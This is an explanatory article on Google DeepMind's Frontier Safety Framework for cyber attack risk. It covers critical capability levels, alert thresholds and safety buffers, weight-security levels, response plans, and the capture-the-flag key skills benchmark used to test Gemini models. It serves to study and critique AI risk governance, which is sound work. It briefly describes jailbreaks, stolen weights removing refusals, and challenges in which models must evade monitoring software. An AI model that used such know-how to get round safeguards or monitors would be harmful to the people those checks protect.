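# Google DeepMind's critical capability levels for cyber attack and the alert thresholds reached by Gemini models

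## What the framework is and how its warning system works

The Frontier Safety Framework is a set of rules for managing severe risks from Google's most capable AI models, the Gemini family. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published it in May 2024 and has revised it three times since. For a handful of fields, including cyber attack, Google defines a critical capability level, at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and sets an alert threshold a little below it. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold, which meant that Google thought one of its next models might reach the critical level. In October 2026 Google could not rule out that a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, had reached that level.

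In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called the risks "beyond the reach of present-day models" and hoped to have the rules fully working by early 2025. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) pointed out two weeks later, so the public learned about the alert only after the model was in use.

Several AI developers have frameworks that state in advance which capabilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI, for instance, has its own "Critical" cyber threshold, which it defines differently. Google wrote the Frontier Safety Framework for itself, as Google DeepMind makes clear on its overview page. Google chose the levels and runs the main tests, and its internal governance bodies decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Outside experts and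 testers only contribute evidence to that decision. Google can also change the framework and expects to do so. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current text, provides for a review at least once a year.

### Levels, thresholds and the gap between them

The framework relies mostly on the *critical capability level*, a capability at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To identify one, Google's researchers trace the foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then determine the minimum capabilities it would need to contribute. For cyber, the harm comes from high-impact attacks, and Google counts only the harm beyond what attackers would cause without generative AI.

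A critical capability level describes what a model can do "without mitigations", meaning before anyone monitors its traffic or blocks abusive accounts. Reaching a level changes what Google has to show before a release, but Google can still release the model if it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

Google uses *early warning evaluations*, tests of dangerous capability built around particular threats, to measure how close a model is to a critical capability level. It compares the results with an *alert threshold*, which it sets "marginally earlier" than the critical level. The threshold may be based on test scores, expert judgement or other information, and version 3.1 of the framework does not give a number for it. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is called the *safety buffer*.

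The buffer exists because Google does not run its full tests continuously and may produce a considerably better model between assessments. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), an alert threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach the critical capability level before the next assessment.

Google publishes no formula for setting the alert threshold, but the reasoning is simple. Suppose cyber capability could be scored on a single scale. The threshold would have to be below the critical level by at least the largest plausible gain between two full assessments. If the critical level is 100 and that gain is 20 points, the threshold should be 80. A model that scores 79 wouldn't trigger an alert, because its successor could reach at most 99 before the next full assessment. A model that scores 85 would, because its successor could reach 105 by then.

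Real evaluations don't produce a single score, but the simplified example shows that the warning can fail if the estimate of *g* is wrong. If progress speeds up and the gain doubles to 40 points, a model at 75 won't trigger an alert, and its successor may be well over the level by the next assessment. To allow for this, Google reserves the option in version 3.1 of testing more often or moving its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer has become too thin.

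When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google is estimating that a severe capability may arrive soon, not that a milder harm is already possible. In April 2026 Google introduced a separate category, the *tracked capability level*, for capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm, but it has set none for cyber.

### From test to response

Google tests a new frontier model against all the levels, in what it calls a critical capability assessment, before first releasing the model to anyone outside the company. It can skip this for small releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance body accepts the risk. Later versions of the same model get a smaller check first. After each round of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from bulk data, Google looks at general benchmark scores and the model's size and origins, and may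 run light versions of the early warning evaluations. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

Google tries to draw out as much capability in its tests as a determined user could. An attacker would connect the model to tools and let it work for a long time, so testing it as a plain chatbot would understate what it can do. Google's testers therefore give the model extra computing power and *scaffolding*, software that lets it run commands and revise its plans over many steps.

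If the model is below every critical level, Google treats its risk as acceptable and can release it, even if it has crossed an alert threshold. When a model crosses a threshold, Google's experts, with outsiders where needed, assess how close it actually is to the critical level and how much risk it poses. Google uses this assessment to shape its *response plan*, which prepares for a later model that does reach the level.

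Most response plans consist mainly of safeguards. Google can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, suspend accounts, verify users' identities and patch *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse. It also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the refusals. Google grades that protection on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. For a model at the cyber level, it recommends "security level 2+", which is RAND's second level with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

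A response plan may also include updating the alert threshold, if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level. This will sometimes be justified, since a test that has become too easy produces false alarms. But Google controls the test, the threshold and the judgement that the alarm came too early. Because the framework gives no figure for the threshold, outside readers could not tell from it that the threshold had changed.

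If a model reaches the critical level itself, Google has to prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument, open to checking, that safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. The governance body must accept it before a general release. For misuse risks such as cyber attack, Google requires this only for release outside the company, not for internal use. The argument may rest on how well the safeguards withstand attempts to break them, and also on what other companies have already released. If a rival's public model is as capable and has weaker protections, Google can reason that its own model adds little danger. That is a sensible argument for any single release, but if every developer relies on it, the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for the rest.

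Google also aims to share information with governments if it judges that a model at a critical capability level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

The evidence often does not settle whether a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL). In such cases, Google uses the designation "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly. It builds a safety margin into that judgement to cover the limits of its tests and of its understanding of the threat. This margin allows for errors in measuring the current model and is separate from the safety buffer, which allows for progress in future models.

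Gemini 4 Argon is in this position for cyber, though the position can be temporary. In 2025 Google could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer before answering, had reached the critical capability level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. After further analysis, Google concluded that it had not.

### Attacking alone and helping attackers

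Google's cyber tests are *capture-the-flag challenges*, hacking exercises in a closed environment that a model solves by finding a hidden string of text. Many hacking tasks depend on an *exploit*, code or a technique that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner hasn't allowed. A real attack involves much more, and Google divides it into seven stages: reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponization (preparing the malicious software), delivery (getting it to the target), exploitation (using the flaw), installation (setting up lasting access), command and control (controlling the compromised machines remotely) and actions on objectives (carrying out the attack's goal, such as stealing data or shutting down a plant).

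In Google's early framework, a model has cyber *autonomy* if it can carry out attacks by itself once someone names a target. *Uplift* is a model's help to people who are still running the attack, either by making it cheaper or by supplying a skill they lack.

A criminal group might write convincing fake emails and know how to extort a ransom, but have nobody who can build an exploit. A model that builds exploits but is poor at everything else would give the group the skill it lacks, yet would fail any test that required it to complete an attack from start to finish. Poor results on full attacks are therefore good evidence against autonomy but much weaker evidence against uplift, because people can do the stages that the model can't.

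Uplift is also harder to measure than what a model can do alone, which capture-the-flag challenges test directly. Measuring uplift directly would require comparing attackers who work with the model to similar attackers who work without it. Google uses the solo challenges as a proxy instead, because it expects AI to reduce the resources that a sophisticated attack requires by automating the key skills, fully or in part. Google DeepMind (2025) had already focused on attackers' costs in April 2025, when it published a way of evaluating AI across every phase of an attack. The mechanism behind the proxy seems plausible to me, but experts still have to judge how the number of challenges a model solves relates to the harm that people could do with it.

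The first version of the framework had a level for each kind of danger. Since September 2025 Google has kept a single cyber level, for uplift. The open question about Gemini 4 Argon is therefore whether it could help attackers enough to add severe harm, which it might do even if it could not run an attack alone. The skills involved are useful to both attackers and defenders, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model as one for coding, office work and cyber defense.

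### Versions and models from 2024 to 2026

Google reports its cyber findings model by model. Some appear in model cards, which summarize a model's limitations and safety results, such as Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' published terms, highlighted the cyber finding in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer than these cards, at more than 90 pages, and its cyber chapter includes independent external testing. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's approach on 13 October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

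In the table, "the level" means the critical capability level for cyber uplift.

| Date | Framework version or model | Cyber status |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Two cyber levels: autonomy, and uplift under another name |
| 4 February 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Two cyber levels, autonomy and uplift |
| Late March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (launch) | Over the alert threshold, below the level, as Google later reported |
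| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Over the alert threshold, below the level, according to Google |
| 22 September 2025 | Framework 3.0 | One cyber level, for uplift |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Over the alert threshold, below the level, according to Google |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Over the alert threshold, below the level, according to ConductAtlas |
| 17 April 2026 | Framework 3.1 | Same level; Google now recommends security level 2+ |
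| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (announcement) | In October Google cannot rule out that the model has reached the level |

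## May 2024: the first version sets two cyber levels

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, a few days before the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies agreed to publish similar frameworks. The seven-page document sets seven critical capability levels, two of which concern cyber attack. The other five cover biological attack, AI research, and what Google called autonomy, meaning a model's ability to acquire resources and run further copies of itself.

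The Gemini models of the time were well short of both levels. Google had tested the first generation, with access to a command line, on a range of capture-the-flag challenges. According to their technical report, *Gemini* (2023), the most capable models solved various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning.

### The two definitions

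A model reaches *cyber autonomy level 1* if it is "capable of fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture". Opportunistic attackers go after whoever turns out to be vulnerable. A limited security posture means weak defenses, as at a small firm months behind on its software updates. Google acknowledged that people with little expertise can already carry out such attacks, but worried that automation would make them much cheaper and allow them at scale. The harm therefore comes from the number of attacks, though each one might be minor.

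Google called the other level *cyber enablement level 1* and later renamed it uplift. A model reaches it if it is "capable of enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks", for example on critical national infrastructure. A single attack of this kind could do severe harm, but it currently takes a lot of skill and effort from start to finish. Google expected that models with better writing, programming and tool use could help amateurs past the difficult steps.

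This level covers only help to amateurs, so a model could make a professional criminal gang far more dangerous without reaching it. For biological attack, Google set separate levels for help to non-experts and help to experts, but it set no expert level for cyber. By September 2025 the definition no longer mentioned amateurs. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) quotes it as covering uplift with "high-impact cyber attacks" in general.

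Google did not specify what evidence would show that a model had reached either level. For autonomy, the obvious test is whether the model can complete an attack on a closed copy of a poorly defended network with no human help. Because of the word "fully" in the definition, a model that completed nine steps out of ten would fail, even though a criminal might be willing to do the tenth.

Testing for the enablement level requires comparing how well amateurs attack a realistic simulation of a target, such as a power company, with and without the model. Researchers would have to decide who counts as an amateur and how much success is enough to reach the level. For both levels, Google counted what a model could do after any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding.

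Google defined both levels by tracing paths to severe harm. On one path, human labor limits the number of easy attacks, so the missing capability is full automation. On the other, severe attacks are rare because few people have the skills, so the missing capability is expert help for people without them. Google published only a sentence or two of reasoning for each level and called its analysis preliminary. It also described the minimum capability in two slightly different ways. The framework defines it as what a model needs to cause the harm, while the announcement by Dragan and colleagues sets a lower threshold, which is what a model needs "to play a role" in causing it.

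### How often to test, and how long the warning lasts

Google planned to set a "pass" condition for its early warning evaluations and use it as the alert threshold. It aimed to run the evaluations every time a model's *effective compute* grew sixfold and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model.

Researchers often calculate effective compute by multiplying the computation used in training by the gain in efficiency from better methods, as in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. For example, using twice the computation with methods three times as efficient increases effective compute sixfold. Google estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

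Google matched the safety buffer to this schedule. It wanted to be confident that a model would pass its tests before the model was within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level.

Suppose a model would reach the cyber enablement level at 600 units of effective compute. A sixfold buffer puts the alert threshold at 100 units. If Google tests the model at 99 units, the test triggers no alert, and the next compute-based test is due at 594 units. That test would trigger the alert before the model reaches the level, as intended, but with only 6 units to spare.

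The time this leaves Google to prepare depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* estimated that training computation grows four to five times a year. Better algorithms add roughly another factor of three, according to an Epoch estimate cited in *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025). Together these give growth of 12 to 15 times a year, so a sixfold increase takes eight to nine months. Google has that long if a model triggers the alert at exactly 100 units, but only a day or two if it triggers the alert at 594 units.

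Testing every three months would remove most of this problem. At the same pace, the model at 99 units would be at 180 to 200 three months later, and Google would still have five or six months left. Effective compute would have to grow sixfold in three months, or almost 1,300-fold in a year, to use up the whole buffer between two tests.

Some estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher than a factor of three. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a factor of about 60 for developers who are matching what others have achieved, though a commenter there thought such estimates were too high. If progress at the frontier were that fast, the buffer would last just under four months, so a quarterly test would still come a few weeks before it ran out.

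The calculation may make Google's design look better than it is. The three-month schedule applied to fine-tuning, but a much larger model comes from a new training run, and Google did not say it would pause a run partway through to test the model. Effective compute is also only a rough guide to any particular skill. The estimates are based on how well models predict text, which *What's going on with AI progress and trends* cautions doesn't accurately capture their performance on practical tasks. A new training method could make a model much better at hacking without changing its effective compute much.

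Of the three leading developers, Google had the widest interval between tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had advised Google on the framework, compared their policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). OpenAI promised tests at every twofold increase in effective compute and Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and both said they would test during training. Anthropic also had a three-month rule. Google was later less specific, mentioning only "a regular cadence" in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), with extra tests when it saw or expected exceptional progress.

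### A menu of safeguards

Version 1.0 lists five levels of security for model weights and four levels of *deployment mitigations*, which limit what people can do with a model once it is in use.

| Level | Security of the weights | Deployment mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor login | Ordinary safety training and misuse filters |
| 1 | Tightly managed access lists; development models kept apart from production models | Safeguards against the particular capability, with periodic attempts to break them |
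| 2 | No unilateral access to raw weights outside the core research team, with some exceptions | Release only after testers show that the safeguards meet a target set in a safety case |
| 3 | Access only through hardened workstations with extra logging | High confidence that nobody can use the capability at all |
| 4 | Weights generally out of reach of any human, on specialized hardware | No such level |

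Google numbers its security levels differently from RAND. It equated its level 1 with roughly RAND's third level, and its level 4 with RAND's fifth. It also acknowledged that the technical options for achieving the strictest deployment level were still an open research problem.

Google did not tie any of these safeguards to either cyber level. The level numbers are unrelated, so a model at cyber enablement level 1 would not automatically get security level 1 or deployment level 1. Google called the deployment options "illustrative" and promised to work out later which ones each capability would require.

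Google had some reason to want flexibility. Misuse can be hard to tell apart from legitimate use, especially in hacking, where a company testing its own defenses may ask a model for the same things as an intruder. Dragan and colleagues also pointed out that strong safeguards can slow innovation and keep useful capabilities from people, and they wanted each plan to weigh the benefits against the risks. But a reader in 2024 could not tell from the framework what protection Google would apply to a model that let amateurs attack a power grid.

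### What Google left open, and how critics responded

When a model passed the early warning evaluations, Google would "formulate a response plan" that took into account the test results, its analysis of the critical capability level and how it meant to deploy the model. Google set no deadline or minimum content for the plan.

If an alert came before suitable safeguards were ready, Google would put further deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. This was the closest thing to a firm rule in the first version. The aim was that no model should reach a critical level without appropriate security, or go into use at that level without appropriate deployment mitigations. Allowing additional protocols is reasonable if the first test was crude, but it also meant that an alert did not have to stop development or deployment. Anthropic, by comparison,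 committed to pausing whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures. OpenAI ruled out deploying any model that it still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards.

Google did not say who would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, approve the response plan or end a pause. It also did not promise to publish test results or tell the public about an alert. It said it was "exploring internal policies" on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" and would explore how to involve independent outsiders.

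Critics focused on the framework's lack of commitments. Google used "aim" for both the testing schedule and the launch date, and the word "commit" doesn't appear in the framework. In August 2024, Google DeepMind safety researchers Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that commentators had "accurately" noted this, and explained that the science was at an early stage and best practices would need to evolve. They argued that doing the work mattered most in the end, and they considered the tests on Gemini 1.5 sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. They also noted that Google has to cover many different uses of its models, while a smaller developer may have one chatbot and one API.

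A reader commenting on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* criticized the promise to draw up an unspecified plan after an alert as "a baseline of zero", and asked what would have to happen before commitments became reasonable.

The state of the science explains some of the gaps well. Google DeepMind (2024) made the same point about safety evaluations in general three days after releasing the framework. If nobody knows how test scores relate to real attacks, a precise numerical threshold may only look rigorous. But in May 2024 Google could already have named a decision-maker and promised to publish an alert, because those were choices about how to govern itself and didn't require better science.

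Researchers also found the capability levels in the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks too loosely defined, according to a review of criticisms in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (Pistillo, 2025). People could interpret the levels differently, which would make them unreliable triggers for safeguards and hard for outsiders to verify. Pistillo cited a British government recommendation that observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model had met a threshold. Google's cyber levels would probably not meet this standard, since two experts could watch the same trial and disagree about whether the participants were amateurs or the attack was "sophisticated".

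Somewhat more precision was possible even then. The "medium" cyber level in OpenAI's framework applied to models that made attackers more productive at key tasks by a set amount, with a suggested threshold of more than a twofold time saving. This was a low bar for danger, but researchers could measure it. Pistillo proposed breaking each dangerous capability into the smaller skills it depends on, with standards bodies agreeing on the list, so that outsiders could check a developer's progress towards the dangerous level.

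Google's plans for future versions included more precise risk modeling and forecasts of when models would reach each level. Shah and colleagues also gave high priority to matching the critical capability levels to particular safeguards.

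## February 2025: the second version says what an alert must trigger

Google published version 2.0 of the framework on 4 February 2025. It stayed in force until late September, so Google tested Gemini 2.5 under it. According to Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company had already used the first version when evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. In version 2.0, Google redefined both cyber levels, recommended a security level for each, named the bodies that approve a response plan, and dropped the fixed testing schedule.

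### From amateurs to costs

| Level | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber autonomy level 1 | "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks" on organizations with a limited security posture | "drastically reduce the cost (e.g. through full automation)" of end-to-end attacks on the same kind of target |
| Cyber uplift level 1 (enablement in 2024) | "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks" | "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks", cutting overall costs or resources by "an order of magnitude or more" |

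The autonomy level now covers models that drastically reduce the cost of attacks, and full automation is only one example of how a model might do that. A model that completes nine steps out of ten would have fallen short of the 2024 definition, but it could reach the new level if a person can do the tenth step cheaply. Google did not say how large a reduction counts as "drastic".

The uplift level changed more. Google was now concerned about "fairly well-resourced threat actors" who could attack critical businesses, governments and infrastructure more often because attacks would cost them less. The new definition therefore covered help to professionals, which the 2024 definition had left out. Google's examples of a high-impact attack include disrupting the key systems of a well-defended organization and causing large-scale, predictable effects on critical national infrastructure.

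An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and Google measures the reduction against what attackers could do with the AI tools of 2024. The fixed baseline matters because progress may come in small steps. If each new model halved the cost of an attack, the fourth would bring the total reduction to sixteenfold and pass the threshold. If Google instead compared each model with the best one already available, none of them would pass. Google gave no baseline for the autonomy level.

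A cost is easier to test than "enabling an amateur" because researchers can estimate it from smaller measurements, without recruiting amateurs or deciding who counts as one. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest measuring how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. They argue that the main danger of frontier AI in cyber is that it could drastically cut the cost of attack stages that have always been slow or expensive or required great skill. For instance, experts can take months to find a previously unknown software flaw.

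Suppose a professional needs 40 hours at $100 an hour to build an exploit, or $4,000 in total. If each attempt by a model costs $50 and one in five succeeds, a working exploit costs $250 on average, a sixteenth as much. Google could track that ratio from model to model and set an alert for when the model's cost falls to, say, a fifth of the professional's.

However, the uplift level concerns the *overall* cost. If the whole attack costs $16,000, the cheaper exploit only brings it down to $12,250. To reach the level, the model would have to cut the cost tenfold, to $1,600, which means making nearly every stage cheaper. If a single stage cost more than $1,600 and the model couldn't help with it, the model would stay below the level. This is much stricter than the twofold time saving on key tasks that OpenAI had suggested for its "medium" level. Overall cost is also a poor measure for a gang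 that lacks one essential skill. The gang may gain a great deal from a model that supplies the skill, but the measured saving depends on what evaluators think it would have cost to hire someone.

The new definition still leaves a lot to judgement. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that putting figures on attackers' costs is "subjective and context-dependent", and they rely partly on experts' estimates. Google called its critical capability levels conservative but said it was unclear to what extent reaching one would translate into real-world harm.

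### From an alert to a release decision

Under version 2.0, as in the current text, Google responds to an alert by assessing how close the model is to the critical level and then writing a response plan. The plan needs approval from "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Google's examples were Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

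The plan depends on the assessment. If the model is still "quite distant" from the level, Google may simply add more capability tests. If Google's readily available safeguards may not be enough, the plan "may involve" pausing deployment or further development.

A model that reaches the critical level itself also needs a safety case. Google develops safeguards aimed at the dangerous capability, tests how well they hold up, and considers how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. The model can go into general release only after a governance body accepts the safety case. After release, Google updates the safety case as testers try to break the safeguards and as its understanding of the threat changes.

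| Step | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Assess the model's distance from the level and the risk it poses | Alert threshold |
| Write a response plan and submit it for approval | Alert threshold |
| Apply safeguards against the capability | Alert threshold if the plan includes them, otherwise the critical level |
| Write a safety case | Critical level |
| Hold back general availability until a governance body accepts the safety case | Critical level |
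| Protect the weights at the recommended security level | Critical level |

An alert therefore obliges Google to look more closely and to have an approved plan, but not to delay a release. Google set no deadline for the plan and did not require it to be ready before releasing the model that caused the alert. That may be reasonable, because a model between the alert threshold and the critical level should not yet have the dangerous capability, and the plan is mainly for its successors. But the safety buffer is meant to give Google time to prepare, and without a deadline that time can run out before Google is ready.

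The first version was somewhat stricter about what would happen if safeguards weren't ready in time. Under that version, Google "would" put work on hold or implement additional protocols, whereas under the 2025 version a plan "may" include a pause. But the 2025 version made the requirement at the critical level more definite by requiring an approved safety case for every misuse level, instead of the illustrative safeguards listed in 2024.

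Google based the new process on the second level of the old menu, but left out two details. At that level, Google would have set a target for how well the safeguards had to work, to keep incidents below a number fixed in advance. A red team (testers who act as attackers) would also have checked the safeguards before release. Version 2.0 has no such number, and Google mentions red-teaming only in the review after release, although the "assurance evaluations" it requires before release could include it.

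The release requirement applied only to general availability, which Google defined as public deployment for production use "without the imposition of significant user or use restrictions". Google could therefore give a restricted group of customers access to a model at the cyber level before anyone had approved its safety case. In version 3.0, seven months later, Google extended the requirement to external deployments in general.

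Google also did not promise to tell anyone about an alert. It aimed to inform governments only when a model had reached a critical level, and it would only "consider" sharing information with other outside organizations. Google could therefore follow its procedure in full without the public learning that a model had crossed the alert threshold.

### Security level 2 and the case for stopping there

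For both cyber levels, Google recommended protecting the model's weights at about level 2 of the five security levels defined in RAND (2024). Each security level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop. Level 2 covers most "professional opportunistic efforts", such as attacks by a skilled hacker who isn't trying very hard to breach this particular target. Level 3 covers organized cybercrime groups and insiders, and level 4 covers most standard operations by leading state hacking groups.

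At level 2, a company keeps its weights on servers rather than on employees' machines, logs sensitive access, guards its data centers and pays for outside security reviews. RAND warned that level 2 does not address the threat from insiders, who are "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". At level 3, far fewer people have access to the weights, and those who do must use software that makes copying difficult. Google adopted RAND's goals for each level, but not its lists of measures.

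This was a modest recommendation. By Google's rough conversion in 2024, even the mildest of the heightened security levels in version 1.0 corresponded to RAND's third level (SL3). In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading labs were "somewhere around just finishing SL2", but noted that no lab states this publicly. Google said that its actual security might often exceed the recommendation.

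Google's reason was that defenders would benefit too. If models become good enough to reach a cyber level, "cybersecurity may improve correspondingly", which leaves the net harm from a theft "relatively ambiguous". Stricter security slows down research, and Google did not think an ambiguous harm justified that. Google made the argument more specific in version 3.0, citing "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" as likely responses to a theft.

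Nobody can recall stolen weights. According to RAND, a leading model had already "irreversibly leaked" at least once and perhaps twice, based on press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Whoever has the weights can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, and RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its announcement that access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards". The refusals, account bans and monitoring in a safety case would not stop someone who had stolen the weights.

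Google can answer part of this objection. A stolen model stays as capable as it was when it was stolen, while defenders keep improving. If defenders use similar models to find and fix the flaws it can exploit, the stolen model becomes less dangerous over time, and the total harm depends mostly on how quickly they adapt.

But not all defenders will adapt quickly. The autonomy level concerns organizations with weak defenses, which are often the last to install updates, so they may remain vulnerable for months after a fix is available. Defenders may also not know they need to hurry. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years, and a company can't warn anyone about a theft it hasn't noticed.

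The recommendation also fits poorly with the new definition of uplift. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, Google justified level 2 security partly because the people who would benefit most have few resources and probably could not steal a model. It could not use that argument for cyber, where it was worried about well-resourced attackers with hacking experience, who are the most likely to get past level 2.

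The prospect of better defense is a reasonable argument against the most expensive protection, which would have to withstand determined state attackers. It is a weaker argument for stopping at level 2 rather than level 3, especially since level 2 does not cover insiders. In April 2026, Google added measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but gave the same reason for not going further.

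### A looser schedule and a condition about rivals

In version 2.0 Google intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional jump in capability. It no longer tied its testing to effective compute or to months of fine-tuning.

Google had a good reason to move away from effective compute. Developers had learned to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer while in use, which adds capability without further training. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, called this "a different type of capability" in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), and said that evaluations had to evolve because of it and the spread of AI agents. Google could still have kept a simple limit on the number of months between tests. It is hard to judge whether an alert threshold is low enough without knowing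 when the next tests will be, and outsiders lost any way of telling whether a test was late.

The other change was a condition that version 1.0 did not contain. Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google DeepMind described security as a collective-action problem, in which one developer's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them. For example, if only four of five companies with equally capable models protect them well, a thief can still steal the fifth company's model.

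That reasoning works for the security of weights, at least once several developers have comparable models, but it works less well for the rest of the procedure. By testing a model and writing a response plan, Google learns what its own product can do, which is useful whatever its rivals do. Yet Google applied the condition to the protocols as a whole. It dropped that clause in version 3.0 but kept the observation that some protections work properly only if the whole industry adopts them.

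## How the cyber tests work: from challenge counts to the cost of an attack

Version 2.0 set the cyber uplift level at a tenfold reduction in the cost of a high-impact attack. No test measures that reduction directly, so Google counts how many hacking challenges a model can solve, separately estimates what real attacks cost, and asks experts to judge how much such a model would lower that cost. It developed this method in stages between 2024 and late 2025.

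### The 2024 challenges and why Google retired them

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) describes Google DeepMind's earlier tests. The main ones were capture-the-flag challenges at three levels of difficulty. The easy challenges came from InterCode-CTF, a public collection. Google wrote the medium ones and took the hard ones from Hack The Box, a platform where people practice hacking.

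Google also tested vulnerability detection, in which a model reads code and judges whether it contains a security flaw. *Gemini* reports that Google had already tested the first Gemini models this way, asking them to spot vulnerabilities and security-related patches in the source code of individual functions. Such a test is cheap to run and easy to mark. But an attacker who knows that a function is flawed still has to write a working exploit and reach a machine that runs the code, so even a high score would be weak evidence of what an attack costs.

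By the time Google tested Gemini 2.5, the three sets of challenges had become a poor measure of progress. According to *Gemini 2.5*, InterCode-CTF and the in-house challenges were too easy, and the Hack The Box challenges were still too hard. A model could improve a great deal between those extremes without its scores changing much, which is a serious defect in tests meant to give early warning.

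Google also treated these challenges as evidence about autonomy, not uplift. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it had retired them because they added "little signal" to its newer benchmark. By then it had also dropped the autonomy level.

### From 12,000 misuse attempts to 50 challenges

The newer benchmark grew out of work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who started from what attackers actually do. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hacking groups, had catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries. The paper's examples are mostly research and routine help, such as looking up known vulnerabilities, studying a target organization or making a fraudulent email more persuasive.

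These records are biased because they contain only the misuse that Google noticed, and only the requests that attackers thought worth making to the models of the time. Rodriguez and colleagues also consulted outside experts and used security companies' reports and a public database of major incidents, which partly makes up for this.

From this material, Rodriguez and colleagues chose a "basket" of attacks that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to become easier with AI. The idea comes from economists, who measure inflation by tracking the price of a representative basket of goods. Here the goods are attacks, and the price is what an attacker has to spend to carry them out.

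The paper refers to seven types of attack chain but describes only six: phishing, malware, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it stops working), man-in-the-middle attacks (which intercept communications), SQL injection (which abuses a website's connection to its database) and zero-day attacks (which use a flaw unknown to the software's maker).

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the *bottlenecks* in each chain, the stages where attackers struggle to progress. They considered how much time, labor and specialized knowledge each stage takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. For example, a model that sends a million identical emails faster hardly matters, because sending them already costs next to nothing. But writing a convincing personal message to each of a thousand executives takes a lot of work, and a model that could do it would make the attack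 much cheaper.

Google DeepMind worked with outside partners to build 50 new challenges around the bottlenecks. It avoided public challenges because their solutions may have been in a model's training data. In some challenges, the model must find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service. In others, it must complete a task without setting off monitoring software, or reach a goal in a simulated network of several machines.

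Google calls this set the *key skills benchmark* and groups the challenges under four skills:

- Reconnaissance: finding information and applying it to a cyber task.
- Tool development: writing specialized cyber software.
- Tool use: getting routine steps done with common or specialized tools.
- Operational security: staying hidden during an operation and afterwards.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, on the challenges. The model could take up to 30 steps per attempt, with one command per step.

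| Grade | What the challenges demand | Number | Solved by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following simple instructions | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | Using a common flaw that isn't well hidden | 8 | 6 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining flaws | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | Several different insights and substantial programming | 12 | 0 |

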